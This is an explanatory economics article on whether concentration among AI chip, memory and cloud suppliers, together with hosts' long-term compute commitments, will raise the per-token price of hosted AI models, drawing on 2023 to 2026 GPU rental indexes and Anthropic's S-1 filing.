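# Will Consolidation in AI Chips Raise the Price of Hosted AI Models?

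## From AI chips to the price of a token

Hosted AI models run on a provider's computers. Customers use them over the internet and pay for each token the model handles, a token being roughly a short word or part of one. Inference, the process of answering requests with a trained model, requires specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which come from few suppliers. Many companies that sell access to models have also committed to paying for computing capacity years ahead. Will the small number of chip suppliers and these long-term commitments raise the price users pay?

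People who have looked at the question give four answers. Some expect chip suppliers to use their market power to charge more, and users to eventually pay for it. Some think that companies with fixed commitments will have to raise prices to meet them. Others reply that competition among sellers of the same or similar models will keep prices close to cost. Still others think that sellers have set today's prices low to win customers and will raise them later, whatever happens in the chip market.

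*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) showed that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions in 2026, so recent prices do not settle whether consolidation in AI chips will raise token prices. A cost increase can grow, shrink or disappear at each of the several steps between a chip and a token.

### The supply chain

The supply chain starts with the companies that design AI chips. Nvidia is by far the largest seller of GPUs for AI, and AMD is its closest rival. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, mostly for their own data centres. Nvidia owns no factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For AI chips, the foundry is almost always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An AI chip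 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds it data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in volume. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, describes these stages in detail.

Cloud companies buy the finished chips, install them in data centres and rent them out, usually at a price per chip per hour. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer ones whose main business is renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. A host runs models, whether its own or another developer's, on chips that it owns or rents, and sells access to them. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Any company with suitable chips can host such a model if the licence permits it.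 Only the developer and its chosen partners can host a closed model. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

Some customers buy from hosts through a marketplace. OpenRouter, the leading one, gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of models. When several hosts offer the same model, it can pick one by price or speed. Its fee is usually 5.5% of the credits a customer buys (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

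One company can hold several of these positions at once. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models, sells access to them, and hosts models from other developers, including Anthropic. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, supplies it with chips, and sells Claude through its cloud, as Anthropic does through its own service. These overlaps change how chip prices affect a host's costs. When a neocloud raises its rents, a host that rents from it pays more as soon as its contract allows. Google pays no rent when it runs Gemini on its own chips. Nvidia's prices affect it only through the Nvidia chips it also buys, although it still needs a foundry and HBM to make its own.

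### How hosts bill for use

Hosts quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input (the text the customer sends) and output (the text the model generates). Output costs three to five times as much as input, according to Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?*, which draws on usage and billing data from the corporate card and payments company's business customers. Some models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and hosts charge for these too. The lowest rate is for cached input, which is text that the host has already processed. When many requests begin with the same text, such as long instructions, the host can process it once and reuse the stored result.

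The gap between input and output prices comes from how the chips work. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) explains that a model can process the whole input in parallel, which makes good use of the chip's arithmetic units. But it generates output one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, and it performs only about two arithmetic operations per byte read. Memory speed therefore limits output speed, and most of the arithmetic units sit idle.

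The charge for a request depends a good deal on its mix of token types. Suppose a host charges $3 per million input tokens, $15 for output and $0.30 for cached input. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens then costs 4.5 cents. If 8,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the same request costs 2.3 cents. The host's published rates are the same in both cases, but the average price per million tokens falls from $4.09 to $2.13.

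### Four measures of price

A model's list price is its published rate. The effective price is the average that customers pay per million tokens, after discounts, caching and their choice of models. The two can differ widely. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a list price of $3.00, but the businesses in Ramp's data paid $0.62, a difference Ramp attributes to caching.

Price at fixed capability is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score on a given test. It falls when a cheap new model matches last year's best, even if nobody cuts the price of an existing model. The customer's total bill is the effective price multiplied by the number of tokens, so it can rise while the other three measures fall.

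Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the best performance available in 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold by late 2025. The average price that customers paid per token stayed roughly constant over the same period, which is consistent with customers moving to better models. Among the businesses that Ramp tracks, token use grew by 1,001% and spending by 497% between January 2025 and April 2026, so the average price per token fell by almost half.

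Statements about "AI prices" usually concern one of these measures without naming it. When Fortune (2026) reported that tokens were getting cheaper fast, it was describing an effective price, which in Ramp's data fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 for American businesses. Claims that AI becomes ten or a thousand times cheaper every year concern price at fixed capability, and they depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) is about subscriptions and company budgets, and so about the total bill. News that a developer has raised or cut the price of a model is about list price, which is a poor guide to spending if customers change models in the same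 month.

Effective prices also need careful interpretation because they depend on whose purchases are averaged. Ramp's benchmark for April 2026 is $0.72, far below the $1.15 for March in the series Fortune quoted, which suggests the two averages cover different purchases. Ramp warns that its token figures come from users of one of its products and do not represent all the AI spending it handles.

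### What a million tokens cost to produce

On the cost side, one division does most of the work:

Hardware cost per million tokens = hourly chip cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) uses the same formula and stresses that the denominator must be the tokens a chip actually serves, which may be far fewer than it could serve. For example, a chip might cost $3 an hour, produce 2,000 tokens a second when busy, and be busy 60% of the time. It would serve 2,000 × 3,600 × 0.6 = 4.32 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $3 ÷ 4.32, or about $0.69, per million tokens.

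| Illustrative case | Chip cost per hour | Tokens per second when busy | Share of time busy | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | $3 | 2,000 | 60% | $0.69 |
| Rent doubles | $6 | 2,000 | 60% | $1.39 |
| Throughput doubles | $3 | 4,000 | 60% | $0.35 |
| Rent and throughput both double | $6 | 4,000 | 60% | $0.69 |
| Busy time halves | $3 | 2,000 | 30% | $1.39 |

A host whose chips produce twice as many tokens can pay twice the rent without spending more per token. Such gains come from software as well as from new chips. When Patil stored model parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, peak throughput on the same hardware rose by 31% for a small Llama model and by around 70% for two models of a different design, which would offset a rent increase of the same size.

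A host that rents its chips can find their hourly cost on an invoice. An owner has to spread the purchase price over the chip's life and add power, maintenance and space, so the hourly cost depends on how long the chip will stay useful. Yuan and Long spread the price of a $350,000 server with eight Nvidia H100 chips over two years and get about $2.60 per chip-hour. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) assumes a five-year life for a newer eight-chip server that costs $1.013 million including running costs, which works out to about $2.85 per chip-hour.

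Idle time changes these figures considerably. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) estimates that a busy chip-hour costs, before energy, $1.90 if the chips work 90% of the time, $2.40 at 70% and $3.40 at 50%. In each case the owner's expense is about $1.70 for every hour, busy or idle, so more idle time spreads the total over fewer busy hours.

The formula covers only hardware, so it leaves out the costs of training, staff and sales. It also gives an average cost. The marginal cost, or the extra cost of serving another million tokens, is much lower once a host has paid for a chip that would otherwise sit idle.

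### Batching and utilisation

A chip's throughput depends mostly on batching, the practice of processing many customers' requests together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from the simplest case, a model on a single chip. At each step the chip reads all N parameters from memory, at p bytes per parameter and B bytes per second. It also performs 2N operations for each of the b requests in the batch, at C operations per second. The two jobs overlap, so the slower one determines the chip time that each token uses:

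Chip-seconds per token = the larger of pN ÷ (bB) and 2N ÷ C

The memory term shrinks as the batch grows, because the chip reads the parameters once for all the requests in the batch. The arithmetic term stays the same. The two terms are equal when b = pC ÷ 2B, which is about 300 requests with the H100's published specifications. Beyond that point, a larger batch makes every request take longer without lowering the cost per token.

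For a model with 70 billion parameters in 8-bit form, running on an H100 at $2 an hour, this formula gives nearly $12 per million tokens when the chip handles one request at a time and about 12 cents when it handles a hundred at once. Real costs are higher. Erdil's full model also accounts for communication between chips and the memory each conversation uses, and it puts the cost of Llama 3 70B at $0.27 per million tokens when each user receives 107 tokens a second. Part of the increase comes from that speed, since fast generation often requires smaller batches.

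Patil measured the same pattern when running an open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, on two H100s. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25. Both figures reflect artificial prompts and a high on-demand rent of $6.98 per chip-hour, but neither factor affects the 17-fold ratio much. Patil defines utilisation as the share of a system's maximum throughput that it actually delivers, so halving utilisation doubles the cost per token. Standard monitoring tools can miss low utilisation because they may show a chip as busy when it is working on a single request.

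Handling more requests at once helps only up to a point. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the total time to finish a set of medical tasks from 2,034 seconds to 774. Past 48, each user's tokens arrived much more slowly.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, need far more simultaneous users to keep every part in use. Yuan and Long calculate that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model of this kind, costs about $21 per million output tokens on one eight-chip server with sixteen users, and $0.26 on a 96-chip cluster with thousands. They argue for a rival chip suited to small operators, and the eightyfold gap makes their case look stronger than it is. The single server's cost falls to $9.41 with a hundred users, if they accept text that arrives more slowly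 than they can read it. Even so, a host with heavy, steady traffic can produce tokens far more cheaply than a small host that pays the same rent for the same chips. Concentration among hosts may therefore lower costs while weakening competition.

### What "consolidation" can mean

A market is concentrated when few firms supply it. The OECD lists six parts of the AI supply chain, from lithography machines to cloud services, in which one firm reportedly has over 80% of the market or three firms have over 60%. Where entry is slow and expensive, as it is in chipmaking, a small group of suppliers can keep prices above cost for years. The OECD adds that high profits can also reward past innovation and encourage more of it.

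Consolidation can also mean that a supplier merges with a customer or takes a stake in one. In September and October 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems, and it agreed to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, under an initial order of $6.3 billion. AMD instead gave OpenAI an option to acquire 10% of AMD's shares. Agreements like these don't change the number of chip designers. They can lower prices, because a combined firm may add one markup instead of two, but they can raise prices if a supplier withholds chips from its partners' rivals.

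Scarcity, which occurs when demand exceeds what factories can make, can raise prices even in a market with many suppliers, but it ends when new capacity arrives. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, Nvidia's biggest customers learned that servers with its chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15% from early next year* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the increase to memory prices. The increase also applies to systems with Nvidia's flagship Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell chips, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). If a 15% rise fed fully into the hourly chip cost, the $0.69 in the base example would become $0.80. The increase looks like a result of scarcity, and it should ease as memory makers expand. But only three companies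 make HBM in volume, and each has some control over how fast supply grows.

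## The argument that chip suppliers' market power will reach users

When servers cost 15% more, some people expect users to bear the increase. They argue that a few suppliers control each stage of chip production and charge far more than their costs, and that hosts pay these prices because no other chips are as good. Hosts that compete hard have little profit to give up, so they pass the suppliers' markup on to users in the price of tokens.

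Nvidia's accounts support the claim that chip suppliers charge high markups. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 75% in the 2025 fiscal year. Some of that money pays for research, but few makers of physical goods have margins that high.

Commentators disagree about whether hosts or users will pay for chip suppliers' market power. *Economic futures for LLM inference*, an essay in the newsletter Splitting Infinity, calls chip production a "serial monopoly" whose members "can charge markups at each step". It expects hosts to lose out rather than users, because about a dozen companies can make leading models and open-weight models let many more compete. After spot rents for one Nvidia chip doubled in spring 2026, Zaruko's *GPU spot prices just surged 114% in six weeks* (2026) said of AI vendors that rent at market prices, "Either their margins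 compress or their prices rise."

In IBTimes UK's *AI's Growing Cost Problem*, Anastasia Matveeva writes that the largest AI developers get GPUs for $1.30 to $1.90 an hour while smaller firms pay over $14, and argues that this ties the smaller firms' margins to "the pricing policies of a few dominant providers". Matveeva co-created Gonka, a network that offers an alternative to those providers. The comparison also probably mixes different chips. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200 chips on Amazon's spot market. The lower figures look more like prices for older H100s on long contracts.

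### Two markups in a row

In *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950), the economist Joseph Spengler worked out what happens when one monopolist sells to another. Suppose users buy 10 − P units of an AI service at price P, and each unit costs 2 to produce. A single company that makes the chips and sells the service earns (P − 2)(10 − P). Its profit is highest at a price of 6, where it sells 4 units and earns 16.

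If the company is split into a chip supplier and a host, the host buys chip time at a wholesale price of w and earns (P − w)(10 − P), so its most profitable price is (10 + w) ÷ 2. At that price users buy (10 − w) ÷ 2 units. The chip supplier earns (w − 2)(10 − w) ÷ 2, which is highest when w is 6. The host adds its own markup to the 6 and charges 8. Users pay more and buy half as much, and the two companies together earn 12 instead of 16, because neither considers how its markup reduces the other's sales.

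| Who sells | Price of chip time | Price to users | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing chip suppliers, competing hosts | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| One company that does both | none | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| One chip supplier, competing hosts | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| One chip supplier, one host | 6 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Three monopolists in a row | 6, then 8 | 9 | 1 | 7 |

Competition among hosts lowers the price only from 8 to 6, because it removes the hosts' markup but not the chip supplier's, which then makes up two thirds of what users pay. The market-power argument is therefore consistent with fierce competition among hosts. The last row shows the serial monopoly described in the Splitting Infinity essay, in which a foundry, a chip designer and a host would each have a monopoly and the price would rise to 9.

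Real companies can avoid some of this with better contracts. If the chip supplier sold chip time at its cost of 2 and collected its profit as a fixed fee, a monopolist host would charge 6 instead of 8. A large commitment to pay for capacity can work similarly, because a host that owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity has no reason to count the supplier's markup in the cost of each extra token.

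### How much of a cost increase reaches the price

Spengler's model gives the level of a price. Estimating how much that price rises when chips become more expensive requires knowing the pass-through, which is the share of a change in a seller's cost that appears in its price. Glen Weyl and Michal Fabinger explain in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (2013) how pass-through depends on competition and the shape of demand.

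Under perfect competition with constant costs, price equals cost, so sellers pass on 100% of a cost increase. A monopolist with the demand curve used above charges (10 + c) ÷ 2, where c is its cost, so it passes on 50%. It absorbs the rest because a higher price would lose it too many sales. But a monopolist can pass on more than the whole increase under a different demand curve. If every 1% rise in price cuts sales by the same percentage, e, its most profitable price is c × e ÷ (e − 1). With e equal to 3, the price is 1.5 times cost, so a $1 increase in cost adds $1.50 to the price. A market with a few sellers falls between perfect competition and monopoly. In the standard model where rivals choose how much to sell, with linear demand, two sellers pass on 67% of a cost increase and nine pass on 90%.

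These results assume that all sellers' costs rise together, but in 2026 they did not. A host whose contract ended in March had to pay the new rent, while a rival with two years left on its contract still paid the old one. If the first host raised its price, it would lose customers to the second. Zaruko likewise distinguishes buyers who pay market prices from the largest companies, which own their chips or have long agreements.

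That protection weakens over time, partly because contracts end and partly because a host with a cheap contract can sublet its chips instead of using them to serve tokens. SemiAnalysis heard of renters who had divided up their clusters and sublet them. If a host pays $3 an hour for a chip that it could sublet for $6, using the chip to serve tokens costs it $6 an hour in lost rent. The host may still keep its token price low to hold on to customers, but it gives up money by doing so.

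The larger hardware's share of the price, the more users would notice an increase in chip rents. Suppose two hosts each spend $0.69 on hardware per million tokens. One sells an open-weight model for $0.90 in competition with many others, and the other sells a closed model for $10. If chip rents double and both hosts pass on the full $0.69, the first price rises by about 77%, to $1.59, and the second by about 7%, to $10.69.

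The seller of the closed model also has more choice about how much of a cost increase to pass on. With linear demand, it would add only about $0.35, or 3.5%. With the constant-percentage demand described above, it would keep the same ratio of price to cost and charge about $20. That would require customers to respond no more strongly to a given percentage price change at $20 than at $10, which is hard to believe when rivals sell open-weight models for a fraction of that price.

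Actual costs fit the pattern. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by Ornn, a company that compiles GPU price indexes, estimates that a business can run open-weight models on rented chips for $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if it keeps the chips fully busy. Even for customers who buy from hosts, completing a task with the cheapest suitable open-weight model costs about a fifth as much as with a comparable closed model. Competitive hosting is therefore the part of the market most exposed to chip costs, but its customers could face a large percentage price increase and still pay much less than customers of closed models.

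### What chip rents did from 2023 to 2026

Suppliers' market power affects the hourly price that hosts pay when they rent chips. The longest public record of these prices is for Nvidia's H100. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a price history. Its two main series are a composite of many kinds of rental and the range of prices that the middle half of the market pays under one-year contracts.

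| Period | H100 composite, per hour | H100 one-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The composite fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. Cheah's *$2 H100s* described the earlier part of this fall as a burst bubble. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies had plenty of chips and cut prices to keep them in use before newer chips arrived. The cuts came mostly from small companies. The research firm TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged in 2025 while newer competitors lowered the average.

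The middle of the price range for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By February 2026, chips available on demand, without a long contract, had sold out. Many people had expected the earlier decline in prices to continue. Carmen Li, who runs the index company Silicon Data, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people had asked why anyone needed an index when prices would "keep going down forever".

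Rents for newer chips rose faster. The venture investor Tunguz reported that Ornn's price for the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (钛媒体, December) gives Silicon Data's figures for the following months, which show larger increases for the B200 than for the H100 or the even older A100. Some rents then fell. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a Chinese news report, gives Ornn's late-November prices as $9.07 for the B200, $6.53 for the H200 and $10.87 for the B300, all below recent peaks. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents had also fallen, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

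| Index maker | Chip and kind of price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |
| Ornn | B200, completed deals | Six weeks from early March 2026 | +114% |
| Silicon Data | B200, spot | May to November 2026 | +28% |
| Silicon Data | B200, 12-month contract | May to November 2026 | +22% |
| Silicon Data | B200, 24-month contract | May to November 2026 | +14% |
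| Ornn | B200, completed deals | 8 November to late November 2026 | −8.8% |
| Ornn | H200, completed deals | 11 November to late November 2026 | −16% |
| Ornn | B300, completed deals | Mid-October to late November 2026 | −24% |
| SemiAnalysis | B300 and GB300, contracts | November 2026 | −10% |

The rise was smaller for longer contracts, as one would expect if buyers thought the shortage would ease within a year or two. Buyers had been less confident in the spring. Using Silicon Data's forward curve (a set of expected future prices), SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not always cheaper than renting on demand. Some companies were paying extra to be sure of having chips later.

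### Why the indexes disagree

Estimates of the rise vary widely by source. Ornn's B200 price rose 83%, from $4.95 in April to $9.07 in late November, while Silicon Data's spot price for the same chip rose 28% from May to November. The slight difference in periods can hardly explain the whole gap. Measures from a single source can also differ. SemiAnalysis's H100 composite stayed near $2.80 in the months when its one-year contract price rose 38%.

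One reason is that many indexes rely on advertised prices. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices can also stay the same during a shortage. SemiAnalysis explains that cloud companies usually set an on-demand price and rarely change it, so when demand rises, chips sell out before the price moves. An index can then be based on prices at which nobody can rent a chip. The SemiAnalysis composite gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. Hyperscalers had also been slow to cut their rates in 2025, so this weighting probably explains some of the composite's flatness.

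Indexes also cover different products. An interruptible chip, which the cloud company can take back at short notice, is worth less than one that a customer can keep. S&P Global's new daily prices list the two separately for four Nvidia chips, each in dollars per chip-hour and dollars per million output tokens (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Cluster size also matters. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips on a large scale, said in response to the November figures that rents were still climbing steeply for large clusters with fast connections. He said the falls were mostly in clusters of under 5,000 GPUs that did not need fast networks. Musk has an interest in high rents, but 华尔街见闻 also reports that SpaceX was looking for chips to rent and would consider only those already running.

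Contract prices matter most for hosts because most rental by value takes place under contracts. SemiAnalysis estimates that four- and five-year deals with AI developers make up a very large share of neocloud business. The striking spot figures cover only the rest. They are also widely repeated, which can make one observation look like several. For example, the 114% in Zaruko's headline matches the Ornn increase that Tunguz reported. SemiAnalysis has a stake in the market, since it sells price data and helps arrange some of the rentals it measures, though it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. In China, where the 40% rise in one-year H100 contract prices had become market talk, sources in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* put the local increase at 20% to 30%.

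### Price rises by cloud companies

Several cloud companies raised their published prices in 2026. In January, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, raised prices by about 15% for H200 chips that customers reserve in advance. CoreWeave raised prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays's news summary *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. The longer minimum may matter more to a small host than the higher price, because the host has to guess its needs for three years to get any chips from CoreWeave.

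In China, Alibaba Cloud raised its prices for AI chip services by 5% to 34% from 18 April, and Tencent Cloud raised its AI computing prices by 5% from 9 May. According to TrendForce, JD Cloud acknowledged that its hardware costs were rising but promised to leave its main prices unchanged. So companies that face the same suppliers do not all pass on their costs at once.

Alibaba's price increase is hard to attribute to Nvidia's markup because the increase applied to the Zhenwu 810E, a chip that Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head designs. Nvidia earns nothing when a customer rents one. Alibaba may have paid more for memory and other parts, or it may have charged more because customers had fewer alternatives.

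### Market power or scarcity

Having few suppliers can explain why chips are expensive, but not by itself why they became more expensive in 2026, because suppliers with market power would already have been charging the most profitable price. For the price to rise, their power has to grow, their costs have to rise, or demand has to outgrow supply. Chip rental prices more than halved between 2023 and October 2025 while Nvidia dominated the market, so they can fall as well as rise in a concentrated industry. Google's and other rival chips also make it hard to argue that Nvidia's market power grew much in 2026.

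When firms have market power, growing demand can still raise the price users pay. In the example with one chip supplier and one host, suppose demand grows from 10 − P to 12 − P. The supplier's most profitable price rises from 6 to 7 and the host's from 8 to 9.5, even though each unit still costs 2 to make and factories have spare capacity. If chip suppliers competed and could expand freely, the price of chip time would stay at 2.

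Demand jumped in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to arrive by August or September. Customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. Those chips had been built long before, so no supplier's price rise could have increased their production cost. According to TrendForce's sources, an H200 system that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 had risen in value to 3 million after more than a year of use. Tunguz reports that each major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rents, but releases were so frequent that this is weak evidence of a link.

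The best evidence for the market-power view comes from server makers. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. SemiAnalysis describes how server makers then raised their prices by considerably more than their parts had gone up, which is pass-through above 100%. Some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters, so fewer chips came onto the rental market and rents rose further. The server makers' markup therefore reached the companies that rent chips, mainly by holding back new capacity. But server makers could widen their margins only because customers were already short of chips.

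No index maker separates the causes of higher rents, but their sizes can be compared. If the 15% increase in server prices announced for early 2027 raised rents by the same percentage, it would roughly match the 14% rise in 24-month B200 contracts. It would be less than half of the 38% rise in one-year H100 contracts and a small fraction of the 114% rise in Ornn's B200 price. Suppliers' higher prices might therefore account for much of the increase in long contracts, but they cannot account for most of the increase in short ones, where buyers were bidding for the remaining capacity.

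The events of November support the same conclusion. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. It was also offering about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided not to keep, at around $5 an hour for delivery in early 2027. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports both moves and a JPMorgan forecast that AI chip shipments will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply".

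The new supply came from several sources. An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies was preparing over 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building as much as 3 gigawatts, and new American export rules had freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. None of this required a new chip designer or a weaker Nvidia. Rents fell because more chips were about to become available, as one would expect if scarcity had been keeping rents high. However, the falls are only weeks old, and Ornn's B200 price is still almost four times its early March level.

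### The part played by credit

Higher borrowing costs could raise rents even if the chip market did not change. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% interest on 96% of its debt, because most of its customers under contract have top credit ratings. It also reports that buyers of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. On a five-year loan with equal yearly repayments, going from 7% to 15% raises each repayment by about 22%. A cloud company that borrowed the full price of its chips would need to raise the part of its rent that covers those repayments by the same proportion.

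The timing rules out higher borrowing costs as the main cause of the spring surge in rents. H100 and B200 rents had jumped by April, but the bond buyers' demands were reported in November, when rents were already starting to fall. Higher loan costs also apply only to new borrowing, yet rents rose on chips bought years earlier too.

Unequal access to credit had an earlier and probably larger effect. AI developers and hyperscalers could raise money more easily than others, so almost all new chips in 2026 went into contracts of up to five years. According to SemiAnalysis, as relayed by 华尔街见闻, this nearly halted the market for contracts under three years for much of the year and distorted its prices. Small hosts and young AI companies had to rent in that market. They are also the least able to absorb higher rents, so they were the most likely to pass chip costs on to users.

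Lenders could prolong the problem because they usually want a customer with a high credit rating, or a hyperscaler that promises to pay if the customer cannot. SemiAnalysis warns that if this does not change, lending will stop once hyperscalers can guarantee no more deals. Phillips expects higher borrowing costs to make AI more expensive to provide. If fewer companies can afford to build data centres, there will be less spare capacity when demand next rises, and companies that already own chips will be able to charge more for them.

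## The argument that fixed spending commitments will force prices up

Another argument for higher token prices is that hosts will eventually have to charge users more to cover the hundreds of billions of dollars they have agreed to spend on future capacity. Lenders finance data centres largely because customers such as these hosts have promised to pay for the capacity.

*AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up* (2026), an article on the workplace analyst Josh Bersin's website, argues that AI developers that go public will be under pressure to show a profit on what they sell, "so they'll raise prices". Tangermann (2026), in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*, expects business customers to bear the cost of the data-centre boom. He cites Will Sommer of the research firm Gartner, who estimates that AI companies need nearly $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2029 to cover their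 spending. Gartner calculates that with a profit margin of 10% per token, token use would have to grow 50,000 to 100,000 times by 2030. A higher margin would require less growth, so estimates like this lead people to expect price rises.

Selling more tokens may not be enough to cover these spending commitments. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, notes that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but that token prices are falling almost as fast as volumes grow. A host that sells ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price earns the same revenue as before, and it still has to pay its bills. OpenAI was on course to spend $14 billion more than it took in during 2026, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026).

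### What Anthropic owes

The most detailed evidence about these commitments is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before listing its shares, and amended on 2 and 10 November. The table's terms for each cloud supplier come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The last row comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and covers Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide buildings and power and Anthropic leases the equipment.

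| Supplier or agreement | Amount | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
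| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| More capacity on Google's TPU chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, use and prices |
| Anthropic Direct leases | $125.2 billion | Five years | Rent, excluding interest |

The first three agreements are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Together they commit Anthropic to at least $276.2 billion. Except for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, Anthropic can get out of these commitments only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

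The SpaceX deal is much less binding. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, probably in December 2026. But the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could avoid most of the $120.5 billion by leaving in mid-2027. It has already decided to give up some of SpaceX's chips.

### Why the published totals differ

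In late October, commentators' estimates of Anthropic's total commitments ranged from $475 billion to $800 billion, mostly because they counted different contracts. The lowest total covers purchases from cloud companies. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that $389.9 billion of it would go to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That figure combines the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX with the minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the original filing, when Google's was $114.5 billion. So even the lowest total includes a lot of spending that Anthropic can cancel.

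Forlini adds the estimate for TPU capacity to $417 billion of agreements lasting one to 20 years, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven service agreements and equipment leases worth $630 billion, $441 billion (70%) of which is non-cancellable. Herrera and Kahn also give a higher total of up to $750 billion, which includes chip leases. The additional $275 billion matches the Anthropic Direct leases plus the top of the TPU estimate.

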